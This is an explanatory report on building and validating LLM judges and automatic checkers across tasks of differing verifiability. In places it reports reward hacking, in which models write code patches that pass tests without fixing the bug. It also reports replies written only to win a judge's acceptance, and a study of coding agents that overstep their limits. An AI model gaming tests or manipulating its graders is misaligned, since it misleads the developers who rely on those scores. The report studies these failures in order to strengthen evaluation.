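# Designing LLM Judges for Tasks of Differing Verifiability

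## What a judge is and what makes a task verifiable

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades the output of other models. Developers use judges to score benchmarks, compare two versions of a product, monitor deployed systems and supply the reward when training a new model. A judge costs far less than a human reader and works faster. It can also grade free text, which older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE do badly because they only count the words an output shares with a pre-written reference text. But the judge's verdict is also a language model's output and may be wrong. How much this matters depends largely on whether something more reliable than the judge's opinion is available, such as a program that can run the code or a document that states the fact.

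*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "LLM-as-a-judge" and was the first systematic study of the method. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Six chatbots answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. MT-Bench is now mainly of historical interest. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on it in March and April 2026 and found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, performed about the same as GPT-5.4, although the newer model was far better on questions with objectively correct answers.

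### What a judge reads and returns

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write LLM judging as $E \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$. Here $x$ is the material under evaluation, $C$ is the context (mostly the prompt with its instructions and criteria), $\oplus$ joins the two, and $E$ is the evaluation the model generates, which can be a score, a label, a choice or a sentence. Since $E$ depends on $C$ as well as $x$, the prompt is part of the judge. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two older OpenAI models a second prompt with the same meaning as the first, and the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tried.

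In pointwise judging, the judge reads one output and returns a score, a label, or a yes or no. In pairwise judging, it reads two outputs for the same request and picks the better one, often with the option of a tie. Pointwise judging scales better to many models, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but it can miss small differences between outputs. In the MT-Bench data, however, when Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's pointwise scores into pairwise preferences, these matched human votes as often as its direct comparisons did.

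Whether a judge compares two outputs directly or scores each separately matters more when the outputs are about equally good. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, built pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well and differed only in style. Four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 judges gave both answers the same score 85% to 93% of the time when grading pointwise, but declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when comparing the answers directly. On MT-Bench answers, adding an irrelevant feature of style, such as a more assertive tone, reversed about 35% of pairwise preferences and 9% of pointwise ones. In Yagubyan's test of 29 deliberately close pairs, judges also kept naming winners, even though their own average scores for the two answers differed by less than 0.4 points out of ten. On average, 13.6% of repeated verdicts went against the majority for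 that pair. A forced choice is therefore weak evidence of how large a difference is, or whether there is one.

Either format can include a reference answer, a known correct answer for comparison. For example, the judge in *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, reads the goal, a reference answer and the agent's answer, and returns "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect". Only "correct" earns any reward. References help because a wrong answer can mislead a judge even on a problem it could solve alone. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials. When they first had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and then gave it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

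A judge can also use a rubric, a list of criteria that it marks as met or not met, or awards points for. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training in which the judge assesses each criterion and a formula combines the marks into one number. Unlike a single overall score such as "7 out of 10", a rubric lets people see why an output lost points.

### Four degrees of verifiability

Verifiability is the extent to which we can check whether an output is correct without relying on opinion. Four levels are enough for this report: checker-settled, evidence-settled, expert-settled and contested.

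A matter is checker-settled when a program, called a checker, can decide it mechanically by matching an answer, running unit tests or checking a formal proof. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a checker with a judge on 120 tasks that agents carried out in desktop software. Human annotators decided whether the agent had succeeded at each one. The checker, which read the exact state of the application, agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, and the judge, which inspected the record of the agent's work, agreed on 95. Many of the agents' mistakes were tiny on the screen, such as typing two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. Checkers also make errors, but they are the better starting point for tasks like these.

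Other claims, such as a company's revenue last quarter, are evidence-settled, meaning that the truth is on record but someone has to find the source and read it. The AI researcher Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. The evidence also changes over time, so a judge that relies on what it learned in training can reject a true statement because the statement is newer than its data. This is one reason to give judges search tools.

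For expert-settled matters, no single document holds the answer, but people who know the field can break quality down into criteria and will agree on most of them. Doctors can settle whether a medical answer mentions the dangerous interaction between two drugs, but they have more room to differ on whether the whole answer is "thorough". Anthropic makes the same point about research reports in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, noting that experts may disagree on whether a synthesis is comprehensive.

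The remaining tasks are contested, meaning that informed people disagree about the answers and would still disagree if they had more information. When Zheng and colleagues left out ties, MT-Bench voters agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, they agreed only 63% of the time, while random votes would have agreed a third of the time. Contested tasks have no correct answer beyond people's opinions, so a judge can only predict what most people would say or how opinion divides.

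A task's degree of verifiability depends partly on what someone has prepared for checking it. Wei observes that a competition problem is trivial to check with the answer key, and that code is tedious to check by reading but quick to check with good tests. He lists five things that make a task verifiable: agreement on what a good solution is, speed, the ability to check many solutions at once, low noise, and a graded score that can rank solutions. Only agreement and low noise concern whether a check gives the right verdict, while the other three concern how useful the check is for training.

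### One reply with four kinds of claim

Suppose a user says they are new to programming and asks for a Python function that calculates the interest on a loan, along with the central bank's current rate. The assistant's reply contains the function, a sentence giving the rate, and an explanation for a beginner, and its tone is polite throughout.

| Part of the reply | Degree | What could settle it |
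|---|---|---|
| The Python function | Checker-settled | Unit tests, e.g. 1,000 at 5% simple interest for two years must give 100 |
| The current central-bank rate | Evidence-settled | The central bank's own announcement, on the day of the reply |
| The explanation for a beginner | Expert-settled | A teacher's rubric, e.g. "defines principal", "works through one example" |
| The polite tone | Contested | Nothing beyond asking readers, who may differ |

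Each claim in an output has its own degree of verifiability, and one reply can contain all four degrees, so it makes no sense to ask how verifiable this task is as a whole. If a judge gives the reply a single 8 out of 10, it may have overlooked a wrong interest rate because the explanation was charming, and nobody could tell from the number. Even one part of the reply can mix degrees. The explanation may contain a false statement about compound interest, which can be checked against a textbook, and the unit tests are fair only if the user meant simple interest.

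Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, built a training method on this idea. They call verifiability "a criterion-level property" and describe many tasks that combine images and text as partially verifiable. If a program can check a criterion in their rubrics, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response without seeing the correct value, and the program compares the two. All other criteria go to a judge. The method forbids turning a matter of judgment into a yes-or-no question, having a language model answer it, and counting the program's reading of that "yes" as a mechanical check. In the loan example, a program that reads "explanation is clear: true" has not checked whether the explanation is clear. Models trained this way scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher, averaged over 15 benchmarks, than models trained only on a check of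 the final answer. The rubrics also supplied more detailed feedback, so the gain cannot be attributed to dividing the criteria this way alone.

Developers already assign graders in roughly this way, though often by whole task. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a paper on the model of the same name, describes rule-based checkers for code and logic, model-based graders for science and mathematics, a judge with a rubric for research reports, and a pairwise judge for tasks with no verifiable answer. Anthropic combines graders within a single task. In its example of a customer who wants a refund, a check confirms that the refund went through, and a judge with a rubric assesses whether the agent showed empathy.

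### Measuring a judge against gold labels

To measure how good a judge is, a developer compares its verdicts with gold labels, the verdicts the developer treats as correct. Gold labels may come from a checker or from people. The share of verdicts that match can be a very misleading measure of the judge's quality. In the invented figures below, two judges each grade the same 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are good and 50 are bad.

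| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted | 890 | 855 |
| Good outputs rejected | 60 | 95 |
| Bad outputs accepted | 40 | 5 |
| Bad outputs rejected | 10 | 45 |
| Agreement with gold labels | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Youden index (J) | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.12 | 0.43 |

Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. The Youden index, J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information. Both judges agree with the gold labels 90% of the time, yet Judge A accepts four out of five bad outputs. A judge that accepted every output would agree with the labels 95% of the time, more often than either judge, but its J would be 0.

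Cohen's kappa asks how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sides labelled independently, each keeping its own share of "good" and "bad". Judge A accepts 93% of outputs, and 95% of all outputs are good, so both labels would be "good" by chance in 0.93 × 0.95 = 88.35% of cases and "bad" in 0.07 × 0.05 = 0.35%. So $p_e$ is 0.887 and kappa is (0.900 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.12.

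However, a low kappa does not always mean a poor judge. Judge B has a kappa of 0.43 here, but with the same error rates on 500 good and 500 bad outputs, it would have 0.80. Its J would be 0.80 in both cases. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, prefer J for this reason, and they show that it has a direct meaning when a judge compares models. If a model's true share of good outputs is $x$, the judge will report a share of sensitivity × $x$ plus (1 − specificity) × (1 − $x$). The reported difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by J, provided the judge makes errors at the same rates on both. If one model is really 10 points better, Judge B would show a difference of 8 points and Judge A 1.4.

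J is imprecise here because it depends on specificity, which is estimated in the table from only 50 bad outputs. Judge A's specificity of 0.20 has a margin of error of about 0.11 either way. Using J also assumes that the gold labels are true. For contested matters, kappa is the more natural measure because it compares two raters without treating either as right.

Published results show the same problem. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash as judge had a kappa of 0.85 against human annotators on improper file reading. Its kappa was −0.01 on damage to the system environment, where violations were so rare that a few disagreements lowered it sharply. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) reports 95.1% agreement between two sets of failure labels, but a kappa of 0.29. One label made up about 96% of each set, so chance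 alone would have produced 93.0% agreement.

Chance agreement sometimes explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third. But with that much chance agreement, the formula gives a kappa of 0.78. The more likely reason is that their 85% excludes the cases that humans called a tie, while their kappa includes them.

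### Three common biases

Errors that lean in one direction do more harm than random ones, because repeating the judgment does not average them out.

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how much the first-placed answer's share of wins differed from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which was also the most repeatable judge they tested.

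Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers whatever their quality. It was very small in all 21 of their judges, at least with the one prompt they used.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) defines self-preference bias as the extra probability that a judge favours an inferior answer when the answer is its own rather than an equally inferior one from another model. By this stricter test, about 90% of the effect in earlier experiments came from judges being unsure on hard questions.

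## Audits of automatic checkers

Developers often use a checker to produce the gold labels for a judge, so any mistake by the checker counts against the judge. The checker in *OpenComputer* rarely disagreed with the human annotators, but other checkers do much worse. Whether they mostly reject good outputs or accept bad ones depends on how they work.

### Checkers that compare answers

A checker for mathematics answers first extracts the final answer from the reply, for example by looking for a box or the words "the answer is". It then normalises that answer by removing differences that should not matter, such as extra spaces. Finally, it compares the result with the reference answer character by character, as numbers within some tolerance, or as algebraic expressions.

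Suppose the reference answer is "1/2" and a reply ends with "so the probability is 0.5." A checker that compares characters rejects the reply. A checker that converts both answers to numbers accepts it, as does one that subtracts one expression from the other and gets zero. But if the extraction step also picks up the full stop, "0.5." may not parse as a number. Accepting the reply can also be a mistake if the question asked for a fraction, because "0.5" has the right value but ignores the instruction. A checker that only compares values cannot detect this.

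Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checker configurations on 4,990 reference answers that had been rewritten in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning. Every rejection was therefore an error, so the test needed no human labels.

| Configuration | Rewrites scored | Gave a verdict | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math string normaliser | 28,570 | 100% | 95.2% |
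| Cascade: characters, then numbers, then algebra | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX notation | 31,266 | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 22,953 | 100% | 53.8% |

The last two rows show the same library with different settings, which disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Most errors were trivial. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the LaTeX configuration's failures, and both Math-Verify configurations accepted a LaTeX fraction for one half but rejected it when a full stop followed. The DeepSeek-Math normaliser rejected 25% of the rewrites involving fractions and decimals.

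The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer, but it gave no verdict on 12.7% of them. It also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, because its tolerance is 0.01% of the reference.

Xin's percentages are not error rates on real outputs, because models produce some of these rewrites more often than others. The comparison also overstates the performance of the DeepSeek-Math normaliser. Xin scored each configuration only on the formats it is meant to handle, so this normaliser's score leaves out sets, which it always rejected.

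In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on real outputs. They took questions from four mathematics training sets, collected answers from the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and had GPT-4o decide whether each answer matched the reference. Two people checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's labels, with a kappa of 0.93. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was at least 0.99 for every checker on every set. Average recall (sensitivity) was 0.86 for the simplest checker, which mostly matches strings, and 0.92 and 0.93 for the other two, which can interpret mathematical notation.

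For example, the checkers rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4. Recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58 on a set of general-science questions, including physics and finance, where answers take more varied forms.

Errors like these can make a good judge look bad. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a checker has a recall of 0.86 and never accepts a wrong answer. It labels 430 answers good and 570 bad, including 70 that are correct. A perfect judge rejects only the 500 wrong answers, so its measured specificity is 500/570, or 0.88. If the checker's recall were 0.47, as one checker's was on general science, the perfect judge's measured specificity would be only 0.65.

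*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. This is the share of rejections that were mistaken, which is easy to confuse with the share of correct answers that a checker rejects. In the example above, 70 of 570 rejections are mistaken, or 12%. If 900 of the 1,000 answers had been correct, the same checker would have been mistaken in 126 of 226 rejections, or 56%.

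### Adding a model to the checker

The usual repair is to have a language model compare the answer with the reference. A model can work out that 45° and π/4 are the same angle without anyone having written a rule for it. Huang and colleagues tried models alone and in a hybrid, in which the model sees an answer only after the rule has rejected it. These are averages over their four mathematics sets:

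| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rule only (Math-Verify) | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Small general model only | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Rule, then small general model | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Small model trained to match answers, alone | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Rule, then the trained model | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Both models are small by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters each. The general model alone missed about a quarter of the correct answers, partly because it reasoned too much about easy cases that the rule gets right. The hybrid avoids this and uses less compute than calling a model every time.

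A hybrid accepts everything the rule accepts, so its recall is at least as high as the rule's, but it also keeps the rule's wrong acceptances and may add more. On the hardest of the four sets, adding the general model raised recall from 0.88 to 0.90, while the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 4.6%. Whether the higher recall justifies the extra errors depends on how the verdicts will be used. The trained model was clearly better on the same set, with a recall of 0.98 and 2% of its acceptances wrong.

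A poor model can reject more correct answers and accept more wrong ones than a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The Youden index was therefore 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the model.

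Models also accept some answers that no rule would. Huang and colleagues submitted replies that contained no solution, only text meant to win acceptance. Some models that write out their reasoning before the verdict were highly vulnerable, and one accepted one kind of reply 78% of the time. Two models trained to give only a verdict accepted at most about 1% of replies of the main kinds tested. The models were open and mostly small, and have since been superseded. The hybrid design does not protect against this, because the rule rejects such replies and the design sends whatever the rule rejects to the model.

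### Unit tests

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with those the test author expected. In the earlier loan example, the one test shown checks for the answer 100, so a function that always returns 100 passes. A correct function named "loan_interest" fails if the test looks for one named "interest".

Early audits mostly found tests that were too weak. Gupta and Joshi report that giving HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, 80 times as many tests lowered models' measured pass rates by as much as 28.9%. On MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of one group of programs that extended tests rejected. When people inspected such cases, only about half of the programs were wrong, because the extended tests also had errors.

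Newer audits cover SWE-bench and its successors, in which a model gets a real bug report from an open-source project and must write a patch (a change to the code). The patch must pass two sets of tests that the model doesn't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other should pass both before and after the fix, to check that nothing else broke.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had models try to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. The audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that engineers had screened for faults. Rajan ran each passing patch beside the reference patch to see whether they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently on 22.4% of tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did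 so on 57.8%. These rates depend on the model as well as the tests, so they are not a fixed property of the benchmark.

A patch can also differ from the reference without being wrong. For Sonnet 5.5, the difference appeared on an input mentioned in the bug report in only 21.8% of tasks. Some patches that looked like cheating were correct. When Rajan withheld the reference patch, 31% of Sonnet 5.5's passing patches matched it.

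Wrong patches also pass without any attempt to cheat. Rajan examined 873 passing patches from the data used to train an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case the bug report describes, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged 6.9% of all 873 to be wrong fixes. No human labelled the patches, and in other model reviews, the share judged wrong ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%.

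*TestJack* (2026) has agents use the task description to write new tests for each passing patch, targeting requirements the patch may violate. It keeps a test only if the reference patch passes it. According to Rajan, this method refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks. Because the tests are tailored to each patch, they probably find more faults than a fixed set of stricter tests would.

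Tests taken from real projects also reject many correct patches. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8%, they checked functions that the task description did not mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", which is not in the description, so a valid fix that uses another name fails. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, but the faulty tasks it found still make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

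*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) avoids this selection problem by auditing all 2,265 usable tasks in SWE-Gym, a similar collection for training. For each suspicious requirement in the tests, a coding agent wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the reference on that point, and ran the tests on it. In 1,091 tasks, or 48%, the tests rejected such a patch. Two families of models agreed on 963 of these and disagreed on 128. Running the tests proves that they reject the patch, but models still judged whether it deserved to pass.

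OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's 731 tasks were also broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89 after 23 engineers spent 404 hours on a review. Even after these changes, Rajan found that 23 of 100 sampled tasks accepted a patch written to cheat. Removing overly strict requirements does not fill gaps in test coverage, so repairs have to address both.

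### Passing tests and being accepted by maintainers

Maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, may reject a patch even if it fixes the bug. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. The maintainers did not know who or what had written any of the patches.

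After adjusting for that human baseline, METR found that the share of patches maintainers would merge was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches. Some failed to fix the bug or broke other code, but others were only verbose or did not follow the project's conventions. The gap shows how much a developer misses by treating a coding task as if an automatic checker could settle all of it. It is not an error rate for the tests, because they never measured code quality. The models also had no chance to revise their work after comments, as a human contributor would.

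The maintainers also reviewed some patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 bug reports, and found a valid patch for only one report. OpenAI's 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI sampled tasks where faulty tests were especially likely. A sample of 27 is also too small to rule out a true rate of nearly 20%.

### Proof checkers

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, the core program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and from results already proved. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is proved. But the kernel cannot check whether that statement matches the original problem, which someone had to translate from ordinary language.

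*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how translating a problem into Lean can go wrong. The translation can leave out a condition, such as that a space has finitely many dimensions. It can also include conditions that contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows. Some of Lean's conventions surprise people, such as that 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and that dividing by zero gives 0. The AI system Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but only in a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

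One audit ran automatic tests on about 10,000 problems from 13 versions of five benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, the tests proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Neither number is an error rate, because many warnings are harmless, the same problem can appear in several versions, and more than half of the 398 come from one benchmark, ProverBench, whose files assume many statements without proof.

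These faults can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems whose formal statements were impossible to prove, and two proving models solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. Statements that are weaker than intended raise scores, and pass rates fell when the researchers repaired such problems.

A language model can help find mistranslations in formal statements, but someone has to check what it flags. On 92 problems with known faults, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. Experts can closely read the formal statement of one important theorem, but it is much harder to do this for all 5,560 statements in a benchmark like FormalMath.

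### Why some checkers reject too much and others accept too much

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker errs by rejecting correct work or accepting incorrect work depends on what it checks and who wrote it. A program that compares answers rejects correct answers in forms its author didn't think of, while unit tests accept programs that fail in ways the tests' author didn't think of.

Unit tests reject some correct solutions when their author had only one solution in mind. This is common in SWE-bench, because each project's developers wrote the tests to confirm their own patch and had no reason to allow for other fixes. Models often make worse mistakes of this sort when they write tests. In Rajan's experiments, 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to strengthen a benchmark failed on the reference patch.

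Models can write good checkers when the property to check is precise. For *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs that test whether a proposed counterexample to a theorem works. This property is precise even though there may be many valid counterexamples, so a program can work for any of them without knowing in advance which one a solver will choose. One of the researchers reviewed 177 verdicts on real outputs and traced no error to a faulty checker, though with that sample size the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 2%.

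### Testing a checker before use

Developers can find many of these faults with little effort before they rely on a checker. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated replies known to be right or wrong and ran them through a loose checker and a strict one. Cases where the two disagree show where to look for bugs. A deliberately faulty mathematics checker accepted 83% of wrong replies. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%, and comparing numbers more tightly cut it to zero. For code, the main fixes were to check a function's return values instead of its printed output and to add hidden tests. The experiment was small and Ray planted the bugs, so the zero applies only to these cases.

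A developer who counts only wrong acceptances will miss that a stricter checker can fail to read more replies. In Ray's tests of existing software, Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong replies and a stricter checker accepted none, but the stricter checker could read only 76% of all replies, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. A third checker, for structured commands to software tools, accepted none of 80 wrong commands because it could not read any of them. Xin recommends reporting how often a checker gives a verdict.

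It also helps to suspect the checker when a capable model seems to fail. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, a 2026 study of agents that rebuild old software, reports 28 checker defects, 24 of which withheld credit from correct work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. One useful sign of a defect was that several separately generated programs gave the same answer, which differed from the expected one.

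New tests also need checking, most simply by running each one on the reference solution and discarding it if the reference fails. Asking a judge whether a test works is a poor substitute for running it. In Rajan's experiments, a judge predicted that a new test would reject a particular wrong patch in 61 cases that could be checked by running the code, and it was wrong in 30 of them.

Most audits, even careful ones, use a fixed set of outputs, but a checker's error rates vary with the model that produced the outputs. Huang and colleagues found that checkers had lower recall on answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. During training, the model's outputs also change in response to the checker's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a checker's errors on the trained model's outputs at the start and end of training, and reporting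 the checker's exact version and settings with the results.

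## Tests of judges on questions with known answers

A developer with a reliable checker can use it to test a judge. The developer takes questions with known answers, collects right and wrong replies from a model, shows them to the judge without the known answers, and counts how often the judge's verdict matches the checker's. This needs no human raters, who may overlook a subtle error or prefer the wrong reply because it reads better. The checker can already grade these questions, so the judge's score on them matters mainly as a guide to how well it would grade similar questions that no checker can.

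### How the test pairs are made

In most of these tests, the judge chooses between a right reply and a wrong one. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer hard questions from existing benchmarks several times each. When it got a question right on some attempts and wrong on others, they paired a right answer with a wrong one. Both answers come from the same model, so a judge cannot find the right one by recognising a stronger model's style. There are 350 pairs: 154 on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on competition mathematics and 42 on programming.

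The checker marked some of GPT-4o's correct answers wrong because it could not read their format. To remove these, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers too, and dropped any on which it disagreed with the checker.

The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a pair counts as an error if the judge picks a different answer the second time. A judge that guessed at random each time would pick the right answer in both orders only 25% of the time, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. A score near 50% is therefore poor but better than random guessing, which Tan and colleagues put at 50%.

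*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built 5,352 pairs from programming-contest problems in much the same way, using stronger models to write the answers. The judge has to say which of two programs is correct, which of two repairs fixes a faulty program, or which of two unit tests gives the right output for its input. Contest unit tests supply the gold labels for the programs and repairs, but the judge has to decide without running any code. Accuracy is averaged over the two orders in which each pair can be shown, so random guessing does score 50% here, and the percentages are not comparable with those from JudgeBench.

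### Scores by type of task

These are the percentages of JudgeBench pairs that five judges got right, all with the same prompt:

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51 | 54 | 75 | 60 | 57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62 | 66 | 66 | 64 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59 | 83 | 80 | 93 | 73 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63 | 69 | 84 | 83 | 71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 68 | 90 | 88 | 100 | 81 |

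The table is out of date, since its newest model is from early 2025. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage, because Tan and colleagues chose questions that it answers inconsistently. When they rebuilt the test with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's score fell from 64% to 45%. But GPT-4o also scored slightly lower on Claude's answers (54%) than on its own (57%). Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that Claude's right and wrong answers were harder to tell apart in general.

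JudgeBench's coding questions soon became too easy. Jiang and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro got nearly all of them right. On their own benchmark, it was the best of the 26 judges but scored 82% on programs, 85% on repairs and 79% on unit tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58%, 66% and 53% on the same tasks.

Accuracy also depended heavily on which model had written the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 90% of the time on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only about 70% on its own programs. Jiang and colleagues report much lower scores on a "hard" subset, but they defined difficulty by how many leading judges failed on a pair, so those scores were bound to be low.

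*RankJudge* (2026) tests newer models as judges on synthetic multi-turn conversations and rates them with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959 points, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1867, while Claude Opus 4.7 had 1510. The open model Gemma 4 31B reached 1695 for less than a tenth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's price. The order was broadly the same in every subject area. Elo ratings only compare judges with one another, so they do not show how often any of them was right. GPT-5.5 also generated and verified the test material, which may have affected its rating. Even so, Opus 4.7's low rating suggests that judges should not be chosen by their reputation for writing good answers.

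### Reasoning before the verdict

The two o3-mini rows in the table compare the same model with different amounts of reasoning. High effort added 20 points on reasoning puzzles and 17 on coding, but only about 5 on knowledge. This is likely because a model can find mistakes in an argument by reasoning more, but can't use that to recall a fact it never learned.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models as judges with reasoning on and off, and compared reasoning with other ways of improving a judge. They used RewardBench, a collection of pairs for testing reward models, which score outputs during training. The table gives the percent accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, and its average computation relative to the plain judge.

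| Setup | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, no reasoning | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1.0 |
| With seven graded examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2 |
| With a reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.4 |
| With a rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| With reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8 |

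Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10.5 points and took less than twice the computation, while seven examples raised it by 4.5 points and took eight times as much. Reasoning also made the judge more consistent, with 91% of verdicts staying the same when the two answers swapped places, up from 83%.

Safety was the exception, where a rubric worked best, probably because whether a model should refuse a request depends on a policy that a judge cannot work out without seeing it. Reasoning also did not make a very small model reliable on every kind of task. It raised the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from 64% to 83% on chat and from 52% to 70% on reasoning tasks, but the model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety.

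RewardBench can still distinguish between small models like these, but it is less useful for strong ones. Tan and colleagues note that the best model already scored up to 97% on RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs, and they suspect some of the pairs had leaked into training data.

Reasoning ability also seems to matter more than special training as a judge. On CodeJudgeBench, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B averaged 66%, while Self-Taught, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained as a judge, averaged 56%. RM-R1, which was trained to both reason and judge, did worse than ordinary reasoning models of a similar size.

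### Whether a judge can grade what it cannot solve

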